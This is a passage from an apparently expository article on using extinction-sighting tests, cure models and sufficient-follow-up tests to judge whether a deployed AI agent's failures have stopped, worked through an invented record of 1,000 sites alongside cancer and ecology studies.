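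Solow (1993) introduced the declining-rate version in *Inferring extinction in a declining population*, using the black-footed ferret as the example. Another variant uses only the most recent sightings, usually the last five to ten, and makes no assumption about the earlier rate. According to McCrea and colleagues, nobody can check the assumptions of any of these methods from the sightings alone. They advise choosing one method based on how the records came about, rather than trying several on the same case.

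How often a species is sighted depends on how many animals there are and how hard people look for them. Similarly, how often an AI system's failures are seen depends on how much the system is used, so an operator should measure t and T in units of use instead of months. If customers used the agent in the four-failure example only half as much after month 7, the last five months count as 2.5. The result is then (7/9.5)^4, or 0.29, which makes the quiet period very weak evidence that the agent has stopped failing.

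### How likely is it that they have ended?

The result of Solow's test is not the probability that failures are continuing. To get that, the operator needs a prior probability and a Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds. Solow also derived a Bayes factor for a constant rate, assuming little knowledge of the rate and an end that could have come at any time in the period with equal likelihood:

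B = (n − 1) / ((T/t)^(n−1) − 1)

For the agent with four failures, B is 0.74. Someone who began with even odds that failures were continuing would now put the probability at 43%, and someone who began 90% sure would still be 87% sure. For the monk seal, B is 0.18, so even odds become a 15% chance that the species survives, much higher than the 0.022 from the test.

McCrea and colleagues describe an extension to declining rates and recommend checking how much the conclusion changes with the prior. The right model can also depend on facts from outside the record. Caley and Barry (2014), in *Quantifying Extinction Probabilities from Sighting Records*, studied red foxes in Tasmania. Because foxes are an invasive species there, they considered it inappropriate to assume that the population was shrinking, as one might for a native species close to extinction. Similarly, a newly installed agent's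 failures may be declining because the worst sites failed first, or the agent may be getting harder requests as customers grow used to it.

### Declared over too soon

Before there were formal tests, conservationists often declared a species extinct if nobody had seen it for 50 years. Such judgements were sometimes wrong. People believed that Leadbeater's possum, an Australian marsupial, had died out by the early 1900s, but it was found again in 1961. Melville, Chaplin and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy and conservation of grassland earless dragons*, argue that it might have been protected much sooner if people had not assumed it was extinct. Similarly, a vendor that wrongly declared that its system had stopped failing, and then cut back its monitoring, would make the mistake harder to discover.

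Formal tests for extinction can disagree about the same animal. Melville and colleagues applied five of them to a small lizard from the grasslands around Melbourne, last reliably seen in 1969. Using only the most reliable records, the constant-rate test gave an extinction date of 1993, while the declining-rate test classed the lizard as still alive. When they added some doubtful sightings from 1988 and 1990, the two tests gave extinction dates of 2011 and 2016. They called the results equivocal and recommended more surveys. A few ambiguous entries in a failure log could change an operator's conclusion just as much.

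The World Health Organization declares an Ebola outbreak over 42 days after the last patient has recovered or been buried. That is twice the longest usual incubation period, so anyone whom that patient infected should have fallen ill by then. The rule can still fail, because the virus can persist in some survivors for months. The organization declared Liberia free of Ebola transmission in May 2015, and new cases appeared at the end of June. Faults in an AI system have no known incubation period, so an operator has no comparable basis for choosing a waiting time.

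### Choosing the quiet period afterwards

The rule of three gives the stated confidence only if the operator did not pick the period because it was quiet. If an agent fails once a month on average and never improves, the chance that three particular months pass without a failure is 5%, but the chance of at least one quiet three-month stretch in five years is about 97%. An operator who looks for such a stretch and applies the rule to it can therefore almost always conclude that the failure rate is lower than it really is. Checking the log every month and stopping once the gap looks long enough creates the same problem.

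Counting back from a fixed date is safer. If the vendor had decided before installation to review the record at month 12, it could measure the failure-free period from the last failure and the bound would still be valid. The bound would be too low only if the system had no failures in the exposure just before the review that would produce three on average, and the chance of that is 5%.

The vendor could make a less obvious mistake in how it selects sites. The 940 remaining sites ran for all 12 months without a failure, but only their exposure from month 8 onward, after the vendor had identified the group, is a fair test of it. The sites are in the group because they did not fail in the first seven months, so counting those months as evidence leaves out the 60 sites that did. The vendor would therefore be wrong to use the full total of 11,280 to claim a bound of one failure per 3,760 site-months.

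Solow's test has the same weakness if someone runs it because they noticed a long gap. An operator who tracks 20 types of failure, all continuing at constant rates, and tests each at the 5% level should expect to wrongly conclude that about one type has stopped.

Choi and colleagues require developers to set the performance bar, the tolerance, the confidence level and the number of runs before training starts. A developer who wants more runs after a disappointing result must start a new card that also reports the old one. Each attempt adds another chance of a wrong approval, so a developer who expects to need several attempts must divide the permitted error among them in advance.

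## Cure models for many deployments of one system

Using a single failure rate for the vendor's 940 remaining sites assumes that they are all equally prone to failure. A cure model divides sites into susceptible ones, which will fail if they run for long enough, and cured ones, which never will. The timing of past failures helps the analyst estimate how many sites are cured. This estimate is more informative than an upper bound on the failure rate, but it requires stronger assumptions.

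### A mixture of two groups

Let p be the cure fraction and S0(t) the probability that a susceptible site has not failed by time t. The survival function for all the sites together is:

S(t) = p + (1 − p) × S0(t)

Every susceptible site fails eventually, so S0(t) falls to zero and the curve levels off at p. Statisticians call this the mixture cure model. (Many papers use p for the susceptible share instead.)

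Boag introduced the model in 1949, using records of cancer patients in England. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024) describe the reasoning in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*. Survival times among patients who died of cancer followed a lognormal distribution quite well. But many patients treated early were alive and free of symptoms ten years later, which suggested that treatment had permanently cured some of them. Boag fitted the model to 121 women with breast cancer. The estimated cure fraction, based on the plateau in their survival curve, is 30% (95% interval 19% to 48%).

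Berkson and Gage followed in 1952 with a version in which susceptible patients face a constant risk, so their survival times are exponential. *Cure models in survival analysis* (Amico and Van Keilegom, 2017) explains that the same equation has spread to other fields under other names. Engineers use it for groups of devices in which some never fail, and call it a limited failure population model, a term associated with a 1987 paper by Meeker. Economists call it a split population model and apply it to unemployed people, some of whom never find another job.

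Ignoring a cure fraction can bias estimates of how subjects' characteristics affect their risk of failure. Amico and Van Keilegom simulated 250 datasets of 300 subjects each, with a cure fraction of 32%, and estimated the effects of two characteristics. The standard method, a Cox model, gave badly biased estimates because it treated every subject as susceptible. The mixture model's estimates had very little bias.

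### Fitting the model to the invented record

To fit the model, an analyst looks for the values of p and S0 that make the observed record most probable. A site that failed at time t_i must have been susceptible, so it contributes 1 − p multiplied by f0(t_i), the probability density of failure times among susceptible sites. A site that had not failed when observation ended at t_i may be cured, or it may be susceptible and not have failed yet. The likelihood multiplies these contributions together:

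L = [product over failed sites of (1 − p) × f0(t_i)] × [product over unfailed sites of (p + (1 − p) × S0(t_i))]

The difficulty is that nobody knows which unfailed sites are susceptible. If the analyst did know, p would simply be the share of cured sites, and the susceptible sites alone would determine S0. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm fills the gap with probabilities. It starts from a guess and repeats two steps:

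1. Calculate the probability w_i that each site is susceptible. For a failed site this is 1. For an unfailed site it is w_i = (1 − p) × S0(t_i) / [p + (1 − p) × S0(t_i)].
2. Estimate p and S0 again, counting each site as a fraction w_i of a susceptible site. With n sites, the new p is 1 − (sum of w_i) / n. If failure times are exponential, their new mean is (sum of w_i × t_i) / (number of failures).

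Suppose the vendor assumes exponential failure times, places each failure in the middle of its month, and starts with guesses of 0.8 for p and 3 months for the mean. Each of the 940 unfailed sites then has a 0.46% probability of being susceptible, so together they count as 4.3 susceptible sites. Adding the 60 failed sites makes 64.3, and the new estimate of p is 0.936. The failed sites ran for 123 site-months before failing, and the other 4.3 add 51, so the new mean is 174 / 60, or 2.9 months. After a few more rounds, the estimates settle at 0.94 and 2.1 months. Using the monthly counts directly, without the mid-month assumption, gives a mean of 2.04 months.

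The table compares the record with a model in which p is 0.94 and the mean is 2 months. Its last column gives the probability that a site with no failure so far is cured.

| Month | Observed first failures | Expected first failures | Probability cured at period's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 23.6 | 0.963 |
| 2 | 15 | 14.3 | 0.977 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.7 | 0.986 |
| 4 | 7 | 5.3 | 0.991 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.995 |
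| 6 | 3 | 1.9 | 0.997 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.998 |
| 8–12 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.9998 |

The model fits the data closely. It predicts 1.7 failures in the last five months, when none occurred, but under the model the chance of seeing none is about 19%.

### The probability that a surviving site is cured

When the agent is first installed, a site has a 0.94 probability of being cured. The probability rises as susceptible sites fail and leave the group. Of 60 susceptible sites, the model predicts that 13.4 will still be running without a failure after three months, alongside all 940 cured ones. The probability that a surviving site is cured is therefore 940 / 953.4, or 0.986. After 12 months only 0.15 susceptible sites remain on average, and the probability is 0.9998. The general formula is:

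P(cured, given no failure by t) = p / S(t)

An analyst can also solve the formula for how long a site must run before the probability reaches a chosen level. In this example, it takes 3.7 months to reach 99% and 8.3 months to reach 99.9%.

Even at a probability of 0.9998 per site, an average of 0.15 susceptible sites remain among the vendor's 940. They would produce nearly 0.15 failures on average over the next 12 months, slightly more than the vendor's tolerance of 0.1. A thirteenth month without a failure would lower that figure to 0.09. By contrast, the rule of three gave an upper limit of 7.2 failures and required 30 more years of observation.

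The cure model supports a much stronger conclusion from the same record because it assumes that every susceptible site fails on the same fast schedule. Suppose instead that none of the 940 sites is cured and that each fails after 10,000 months on average. The chance of no failures among them in the last five months would still be better than 60%, so the record would look much the same. But the vendor should then expect 1.1 failures over the next 12 months, more than ten times its tolerance. All the probabilities of cure above assume that there is no such slow-failing group, and whether the data can rule one out depends on the length of follow-up.

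Dropping the exponential assumption does not solve the problem. Maller and colleagues describe an estimator that takes both the cured fraction p and the survival probability S(t) from the Kaplan-Meier curve. After the last observed failure the two are equal, so the estimated probability that a surviving site is cured is exactly 1. They warn that this overestimates the true probability if follow-up is too short. In Boag's data, the survival curve is flat after about 90 months except for one death at 120.6 months, so declaring every surviving patient cured at 90 months would have been wrong for at least one of them.

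Amico and Van Keilegom describe a common rule for fitting cure models, the zero-tail constraint, which treats everyone still under observation after the last failure as cured. They note that it may count too many people as cured. One alternative is to fit an exponential or Weibull curve to the tail, which allows for some later failures.

The formula gives every site with 12 failure-free months the same probability, 0.9998, even if the sites do very different work. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues note that the mixture model is not a tool for classifying individuals. Doctors have still found such probabilities useful. Maller and colleagues cite a study of more than 10.5 million cancer cases that estimated each patient's probability of cure, to help decide who could reasonably receive an organ transplant.

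### Sites with several latent causes

The mixture model does not explain why some sites are susceptible. The promotion-time cure model, which researchers developed for cancer in the 1990s, gives a possible mechanism. It assumes that a random number of cancerous cells remain active after treatment, and that each takes a random time to grow into a tumor. The patient relapses when the first tumor appears, and is cured if treatment left no active cells.

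For an AI agent, the latent causes could be the kinds of request in a customer's work that reach a fault, each of which takes some time to come up. Suppose the number of causes N at a site follows a Poisson distribution with mean θ, and each cause has produced a failure by time t with probability F(t), independently of the others. A site with N causes survives to time t with probability (1 − F(t))^N. Averaging over N gives:

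S(t) = sum over N of [e^(−θ) × θ^N / N!] × (1 − F(t))^N = e^(−θ × F(t))

As t increases, F(t) approaches 1 and the curve levels off at e^(−θ), the probability that a site has no causes.

A cure fraction of 0.94 corresponds to an average of 0.062 causes per site. Of 1,000 sites, about 58 would have one cause and two would have more than one, so the promotion-time and mixture models give almost the same results. They differ more when the cure fraction is low. At Boag's cure fraction of 30%, the average number of causes, θ, is 1.2, and nearly half of the susceptible patients would have at least two.

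The number of causes at each site matters if the vendor repairs sites one at a time. Removing the cause of a site's first failure cures the site only if it had no other causes. The Poisson assumption may be too optimistic, because a customer with one unusual kind of request probably has others. If so, the causes are concentrated at fewer sites, and a site that has failed once is more likely to fail again than the model predicts.

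### What affects whether a site fails, and when

A characteristic of a site might affect whether it ever fails, how soon it fails, or both. If one site handles twice as many requests as another, and the requests are of the same kinds, it should reach its first failure in half the time. But if none of those requests reaches a fault, the extra volume will never cause a failure. The kinds of document a customer processes are more likely to determine whether the site is susceptible.

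A mixture model lets the analyst estimate these effects separately. Analysts usually use logistic regression for the probability of being susceptible and a Cox model for the failure times of susceptible units. Amico and Van Keilegom illustrate this with 286 breast cancer patients, for whom the event was the spread of the cancer to a distant part of the body. The survival curve levels off at around 60% and stays flat for about 2,770 days.

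Older patients were less likely to be susceptible, but age had no significant effect on timing. The tumor's estrogen receptor status did not significantly affect whether the cancer spread, but among susceptible patients, the risk at any given time was 2.8 times lower for those with receptor-positive tumors. A method that combined the two effects could have mistaken delayed spread for a cure.

In the basic promotion-time model, a higher θ means both that more sites are susceptible and that susceptible sites fail sooner, because each has more causes that could act first. Later versions separate these effects by letting characteristics affect F(t) as well. With only 60 failures, however, the vendor could estimate the effects of just a few characteristics with any precision.

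### What "cured" means when every site runs the same model

Because all the sites share one agent and its faults, "cured" describes a pairing of the agent with a particular use.

Some evidence suggests that failures depend on such pairings. METR, a research organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has run agents repeatedly on the same tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis which found that an agent's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The agent is the same in every run, so much of the outcome depends on the task.

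A cure fraction therefore depends on the customer base as well as the agent. Suppose that 200 of the vendor's 1,000 sites process scanned documents, and that 40 of them failed, compared with 20 of the other 800. The cure fractions are then about 0.80 and 0.975. If half of the next 1,000 customers process scanned documents, the overall cure fraction will be about 0.89, and roughly 110 sites will eventually fail instead of 60, even though the agent has not changed. An analyst who estimates p separately for each kind of customer can predict this, as long as the new customers otherwise resemble the old ones.

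Shared use also makes p less certain than it would be if the sites were independent. The likelihood treats the sites as 1,000 independent observations, which gives a 95% interval for p of about 0.925 to 0.955. If the sites instead belong to 50 companies with 20 sites each, and similar work within each company produces a correlation of 0.2 between its sites' outcomes, the interval is more than twice as wide, from about 0.91 to 0.97.

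Correlation over time is harder to handle. In a standard cure model, a cured unit stays cured, so the model cannot represent a change to a shared tool that makes cured sites susceptible again. Bladt and Yslas (2026), in *Cure models*, allow the opposite change, in which a susceptible unit becomes immune during follow-up. A site might become immune if its staff learned to avoid the requests that the agent handles badly, but only for as long as they kept avoiding them.

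### Survival studies of language models

In 2025 and 2026, several researchers applied survival analysis to language models. None of the studies described here estimates a cure fraction, although some of their data would suit a cure model.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied how long nine models would keep to a correct answer under pressure. Each conversation began with one of 700 academic questions. If the model answered correctly, it received up to eight follow-up messages meant to change its answer, for example by appealing to expert opinion or falsely claiming that it had agreed to something else. The event was the first wrong answer, and conversations without one were censored after the eighth message. The data covered 36,951 turns.

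Models that describe how each factor stretches or shortens the time to failure had about half the prediction error of Cox models (0.18 versus 0.34 on a standard score). Abrupt changes between one message and the next greatly increased the risk of a wrong answer. A large total change over the conversation seemed to reduce that risk, which Li and colleagues interpret as adaptation. But the same pattern could appear without adaptation, because the model was probably hard to sway from the start in conversations that lasted through many abrupt changes.

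Li and colleagues also turned one of their models into a monitor that estimates the risk of failure in the next two turns. In a test on 140 conversations, it raised an alert before the first wrong answer in 76% of the 88 that failed, and in 19% of the 52 that did not. A cure model would be useful for those 52 conversations, 37% of the test set. Some of the tested models may never have answered those questions wrongly, while others might have done so at the ninth message. The fitted distributions assume that every conversation would eventually fail.

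*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports a much larger experiment based on the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat immediately or wait for a bigger reward. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a reward of 1 and end the episode, or continue toward a reward of 2 at the end. Taking the early reward counted as failure. The experiment ran 84,540 episodes with eight mostly small or older models, varying the agent's persona, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before acting.

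The agent took the early reward in 17.6% of episodes. It did so at the first step in about 6% of all episodes, and the risk was low after that. The combined survival curve therefore resembles the invented record, with an early drop and a long, nearly flat stretch. But the individual models differed. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, steady risk, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly early. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had two periods of high risk, one of them late in the episode. An observer who stopped watching those two models during the low-risk steps between those periods would have overestimated how many agents would never take the reward.

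The 82.4% describes a game that ended after 20 steps, so it is at most an upper limit on the cure fraction, the share of agents that would have waited indefinitely under the same conditions. It also depends heavily on those conditions. At any step, the odds of taking the reward were 8.65 times as high for an agent told to act as a child as for one told to act as an adult. The same models with a different mix of personas would have produced a different plateau.

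Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, study how many times a model must answer the same prompt before it produces an unsafe response. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, ten attempts will almost certainly reveal nothing. They therefore look for a lower bound, a number of answers that the model will probably give before the first unsafe one. This bound is valid whether the prompt would produce an unsafe response eventually or never, so they avoid the question of cure.

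Their method trains a model to predict these bounds, checks the predictions on a separate set of prompts, and adjusts them until the bound is too high for at most a chosen share of prompts, such as 10%. Weights correct for the prompts that were not sampled often enough to check. The researchers decide in advance how many answers to sample for each prompt, so the censoring cannot depend on the results. They tested the method on Llama 3.2 with prompts that tend to elicit toxic text.

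The guarantee applies to new prompts as a group, not to each prompt individually, and only if they come from the same source as the old ones. It also does not extend beyond the longest observation. A vendor with 12 months of observations could use the same approach to conclude that at least 90% of similar new sites would run for 12 months without a failure, but could conclude nothing about month 13. A cure model does give an estimate for month 13, but that estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

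### Falling risk or different tasks?

The longest-running debate in this area concerns METR's data on task length. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the agent's probability of success. Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another analysis found that the risk seemed to fall as a task went on. That analysis used a Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter k is 1 when the risk is constant and below 1 when it falls. Its estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

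A falling risk could mean that an agent becomes more dependable the further it gets, or it could result from pooling tasks of different difficulty. Hard tasks end in failure early and easy ones continue, so the average risk falls even if the risk within each task is constant. Ord noted this in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao later proved that nobody can determine which explanation is correct from the pooled curve, however much data it contains. The vendor's record of first failures has the same ambiguity.

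Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once. If the risk of failure is constant within a task, the probability that two runs both succeed should equal the probability of succeeding once on a task twice as long, because the total risk is the same. If the risk falls as a task goes on, two runs are riskier than one run of double length, and if it rises, they are less risky.

This method found no evidence in METR's data that the risk falls as a task goes on, for any model. It pointed to a rising risk for each of the five most capable models in METR's earlier data release. The results from the later release were mixed and depended on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao kept only tasks that METR timed with people, none of the ten most capable models showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer, which nobody can check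 without running the same task at several lengths.

Zhao's general framework allows for tasks that an agent would never fail, which would amount to a cure fraction. But the curves that Zhao and Ord fit all fall to zero for sufficiently long tasks, so fitting them assumes there is no cure fraction.

The vendor could borrow the idea of repeated runs and keep logging failures at the 60 sites after their first. If those sites keep failing about every two months, the risk at each site is probably steady, and first failures became rarer because the susceptible sites had already failed. If the failed sites also stop failing, something has changed at the sites or in how customers use the agent, and a model with a fixed group of cured sites is wrong.

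## Testing whether the observation period was long enough

The cure model's estimates for the vendor's agent assume that susceptible sites fail soon enough for 12 months of observation to reveal them. Statisticians call this condition sufficient follow-up. *Splitting the Sample at the Largest Uncensored Observation* (2021) credits the phrase to Maller and Zhou, who defined it in the 1990s. It requires the longest possible observation to be at least as long as the longest possible failure time of a susceptible unit. Cancer researchers test for this condition to decide which results to trust. One study sorted 132 survival curves, four for each of 33 cancer types, by whether follow-up had been sufficient. So far, the case for applying the same tests to AI deployments rests only on analogy.

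### Why a flat curve does not settle the cure fraction

Suppose the vendor had a million sites and the survival curve still stood at exactly 0.94 after 12 months. The cure fraction could be 0.94. It could also be 0.5, if another 44% of sites had a fault that takes more than a year to appear, or zero, if all the remaining sites did. For any cure fraction p up to 0.94, an analyst can choose a survival function for susceptible sites that reproduces the observed curve S(t) exactly:

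S0(t) = (S(t) − p) / (1 − p), for t up to 12 months

After month 12, S0 can take any path to zero. All the resulting models fit the data equally well, so adding more sites would not help to choose between them. In statistical terms, the cure fraction is not identifiable.

If no susceptible site can last beyond month 12, then S0(12) is zero and the equation has only one solution, p = 0.94. More generally, Maller and colleagues show that as the sample grows, the height of the plateau converges to the true cure fraction if and only if follow-up is sufficient. Otherwise, the plateau is too high.

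Another option is to assume a particular shape for S0. If failure times are exponential, the early failures determine the shape of the rest of the curve, and the cure fraction becomes identifiable in principle. But when the curve is still falling at the end of the study, a model with many cured units and one with none can fit almost equally well. Maller and colleagues call this near non-identifiability and note that it makes the estimates imprecise. The estimated cure fraction may then depend more on the assumed shape than on the data.

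### Looking back from the last failure

The null hypothesis of Maller and Zhou's test is that follow-up was insufficient, so concluding that observation was long enough requires evidence. If susceptible units were still failing when the study ended, the last recorded failure should be close to the end. A long gap between the last failure and the end of the study is therefore evidence of sufficient follow-up.

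To judge whether the gap is long enough, the analyst measures the same distance back from the last failure and counts the failures N in that earlier interval. If the n units had kept failing at that pace, the chance of a gap with no failures would be about:

(1 − N/n)^n

The gap in the invented record runs five months, from the end of month 7 to the end of month 12. The five months before it contain 25 failures, so the result is (1 − 25/1,000)^1,000, or about 10^(−11). The observation period looks easily long enough.

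This result depends almost entirely on N, because the formula is close to e^(−N). Three failures in the earlier interval are enough to bring it below 0.05, whether the vendor has 100 sites or 100,000. The result is also sensitive to single failures. If one more site had failed at the end of month 10, the gap would be two months, the preceding two months would contain only that failure, and the result would be 0.37.

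Klebanov and Yakovlev criticized the test in 2007 because longer follow-up does not reliably make its result more favorable. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, by Yuen and Musta, illustrates this with data on 1,233 women whose breast cancer was diagnosed in 1992. With observation cut off at 320 months, the test gives 0.018, which indicates sufficient follow-up. At 340 months it gives almost 1, because a death occurred right at the new cutoff. A new death can reasonably change the conclusion, but an analyst who stopped at 320 months would have had no warning.

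In 2000, Shen proposed a stricter version that uses the ratio of the two times instead of their difference. If the vendor's last failure came at the very end of month 7, this version counts only the failures in the five weeks or so before it. That period contains between one and four failures, depending on their exact dates, so the result is between 0.37 and 0.02. So two closely related tests give very different answers for the same record.

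A third version uses the proportion N/n as its test statistic. *Exact and Asymptotic Tests for Sufficient Followup in Censored Survival Data* derives the exact distribution of this proportion, which the analyst can use to determine how large it must be to count as evidence that the observation period was long enough. The calculation requires estimates of how failure and censoring times are distributed, but the analyst does not know the late failure times.

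*Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2023) evaluates this third version in simulations. It was supposed to mistake insufficient follow-up for sufficient follow-up in 5% of samples, but did so in 8.5% to 21%. When follow-up was sufficient, it detected this in 79% to 100% of samples.

The errors became more common as follow-up lengthened, but this is less serious than it seems, because only about 3% of susceptible units in the longest studies would have failed after the study ended. The simulated failure times had no upper limit, so no study of fixed length could be strictly long enough.

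### Projecting the curve forward

Xie and colleagues proposed a test that takes sufficient follow-up as its null hypothesis. It estimates how many failures are still to come and checks whether the number is too large to ignore. The analyst takes a period that ends with the study and splits it in half. Let a be the share of units that failed in the first half and b the share that failed in the second. If failures keep falling by the same factor, the total share from the start of the period onward will be:

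a + b + b²/a + ... = a² / (a − b)

Extreme value theory, the study of the far tails of distributions, justifies this projection when failure times follow a "light-tailed" distribution, such as the Weibull, lognormal or gamma. The test statistic is the difference between the projected and observed shares. The analyst resamples the data to see how large a difference could arise by chance.

In the invented record, 59 sites failed in the first six months and one failed in the last six. The projected total is 59²/58, or 60.02 sites, compared with 60 observed. This gives no reason to think that follow-up was too short.

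Because the null hypothesis is now that follow-up was sufficient, a small sample favors that conclusion. In one simulation, 30% of units were cured and the study lasted 3.5 times the mean failure time of the others. Xie and colleagues found that their test detected the insufficient follow-up in only 2.6% of samples of 400 units, but in 78% of samples of 1,800. In all of these simulations, a typical sample of 400 contained more failures than the vendor's 60. The false-alarm rate was usually close to the intended 5%, but reached 14% in one setting.

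With enough data, the test can correct a misleading plateau. For 8,618 breast cancer patients followed for up to 19 years, the survival curve suggested that 34% would eventually die of the disease. The projection raised that estimate to 42%, and the test rejected the hypothesis that follow-up was sufficient (p = 0.046).

### Allowing for a few late failures

Many common distributions, including the exponential, have no maximum failure time. Yuen and Musta therefore call follow-up "practically sufficient" if at most a small share r of susceptible units, such as 1%, would fail after the study ends. Their null hypothesis is that more than r would.

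The test needs two assumptions: failures do not become more frequent late in the study or afterward, and practically all susceptible units will have failed by some later time τ, which the analyst chooses. If more than a share r of them were still to fail after the study ended at time T, those failures would have to fit between T and τ. Because failures are not becoming more frequent, the rate at time T would have to be at least the average over that interval:

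r × (1 − p) / (τ − T)

An estimated rate clearly below this threshold is evidence that follow-up was long enough.

Suppose the vendor believes that every susceptible site would fail within 36 months. With r at 1% and 6% of sites susceptible, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.06 / 24, which is 0.025 failures a month across 1,000 sites. At that rate, there would be an 88% chance of seeing no failures in five months. Five months without failures therefore cannot alone show that the true rate is below the threshold, so the test has to rely on a smooth, declining curve fitted to the earlier failures. Yuen and Musta warn that their test, like the older ones, too often indicates that follow-up is sufficient when few units are susceptible, most are censored and the sample is small.

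They compared the tests on the 286 breast cancer patients, whose survival curve stayed flat for years after the last event at month 80. They cut off the data at different dates to see how long a flat stretch each test required. Their own test used a 1% share and assumed that no events would happen after 20 years. Values below 0.05 indicate sufficient follow-up.

| Cutoff (months) | Length of flat stretch (months) | Maller and Zhou | Shen | Test based on N/n | Yuen and Musta |
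|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.367 | 0.134 | 0.538 |
| 110 | 30 | <0.001 | 0.049 | 0.002 | 0.588 |
| 130 | 50 | <0.001 | 0.001 | <0.001 | 0.144 |
| 150 | 70 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.007 |

Maller and Zhou's original test accepted a flat stretch of 10 months, while Yuen and Musta's required 70. The test by Xie and colleagues never rejected the hypothesis that follow-up was sufficient at any of these cutoffs.

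The choice of τ can decide the test's outcome. For the women diagnosed in 1992, with 347 months of follow-up and r at 2.5%, Yuen and Musta's test gives a p-value of 0.007 if we assume that deaths from the cancer stop after 30 years. On the same data, it gives 0.93 if we assume they stop after 40.

Follow-up may be long enough for a whole population but too short for part of it. Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates*, therefore extended the test to individual groups. Suppose a tenth of the vendor's susceptible sites process scanned documents and take an average of four months to fail, while the rest take two. After 12 months, 5% of the slower sites have yet to fail, compared with 0.7% of all susceptible sites. Follow-up therefore meets the 1% standard overall but not for the sites that process scanned documents.

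The extension offers two procedures. One requires every group to pass the test, while the other tests only the group whose follow-up looks least adequate. In simulations with 2,000 subjects in four groups, all followed until only 0.1% of susceptible subjects had yet to fail, the first procedure correctly classified follow-up as sufficient 32% of the time and the second 79%.

However, when 5% of the susceptible subjects in one group had yet to fail, the second procedure wrongly classified follow-up as sufficient for everyone in 42% of samples, because it often selected the wrong group to test. The first procedure made this mistake in 0.2% of samples. An operator deciding whether to reduce human review would probably prefer the first, even though it often requires more observation than necessary.

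Yuen and colleagues also cite simulations by Selukar and Othus that support the 1% standard. Estimates of the cure fraction improved with longer follow-up, but the gains became small once fewer than 1% of susceptible units had yet to fail.

### How much longer to observe

Selukar and Othus also developed a diagnostic called RECeUS. As Silva-Resende and colleagues describe it, the analyst fits a cure model and divides the estimated share of susceptible units that have not failed by the end of the study, S0(T), by the overall survival probability, S(T). A small ratio suggests that a cure model is appropriate. The exponential model fitted to the invented record gives 0.0025 / 0.94, or about 0.003. RECeUS is not a formal hypothesis test, and it does not estimate how much more observation is needed.

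Silva-Resende and colleagues address that second question, beginning with a test whose null hypothesis is that follow-up was sufficient. It compares the final height of the Kaplan-Meier curve with the cure fraction from a fitted model, usually one with Weibull failure times. If the curve is still well above the fitted cure fraction, the model predicts more failures. For the invented record, both figures are 0.94, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis.

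The fitted model also gives the time at which only a share r of susceptible units would not yet have failed:

t = b × (−ln r)^(1/k)

Here b is the scale of the Weibull distribution and k is its shape. When k is 1, b is the mean failure time. With a mean of two months, the vendor would need 9.2 months of observation to reach 1%.

An analyst can instead set the tolerance for the whole population. If the vendor will accept 0.1 future failures among 1,000 sites, r is 0.1 divided by the 60 susceptible sites, and the required time is 12.8 months. The vendor's observation period is then about three weeks too short.

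Silva-Resende and colleagues applied their methods to 30,743 prostate cancer patients followed for up to 6.9 years. The survival curve ended at 0.826, but the model's cure fraction was 0.769, and the test rejected the hypothesis that follow-up was sufficient (p = 0.035). Reaching the 1% standard would take 23.8 years of observation, about 17 more than the study had. That estimate extends the fitted curve to more than three times the observed period, and the researchers caution that choosing the wrong model could change it.

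Their simulations show how uncertain such estimates can be. In samples of 100 with a 75% cure fraction and short follow-up, the estimated time to reach 1% averaged 10.3, with a standard deviation of 36, when the correct value was 4.2. The vendor has more sites, but also a higher cure fraction and only 60 failures.

The test detected insufficient follow-up in 64% to 100% of samples when studies were short, and in 12% to 24% when they were long enough that almost all susceptible units could have failed. These rates are probably too high, because the simulations gave the test the true distribution of failure times. The simulations also included no case of strictly sufficient follow-up, so they don't provide a false-alarm rate.

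### Replacing the cured sites with slow-failing ones

Several of these methods suggest that the vendor observed its sites for long enough, or very nearly. But the 940 remaining sites could all belong to a slow-failing group, like the one in the discussion of cure models with a mean failure time of 10,000 months. Suppose the mean for these 940 sites is 3,600 months, or 300 years.

The slow-failing group would produce 940 × 5 / 3,600 = 1.3 failures on average in the last five months of the record, and the chance of seeing none is 0.27. Over the first seven months it would add about two failures to the 60, too few to notice. When both models are fitted to all 12 months, the record is only about three times as probable under the cure model as under the slow-failing model. Someone who considered the two models equally likely beforehand should still give the slow-failing model about a one in four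 chance.

The cure model predicts about 0.15 failures at the 940 sites over the next year, while the slow-failing model predicts 3.1, about 30 times the vendor's tolerance. If the vendor expanded to 100,000 similar sites, the slow-failing ones among them would produce about 310 failures a year, on top of the early failures that both models predict. The table shows how the results change with the slow group's mean failure time.

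| Mean failure time of slow group (months) | Expected failures in months 8–12 | Chance of none | Expected failures next year, 940 sites | Expected failures per year, 100,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 0.01 | 11.3 | 1,130 |
| 3,600 | 1.3 | 0.27 | 3.1 | 310 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.1 | 110 |
| 36,000 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.3 | 31 |
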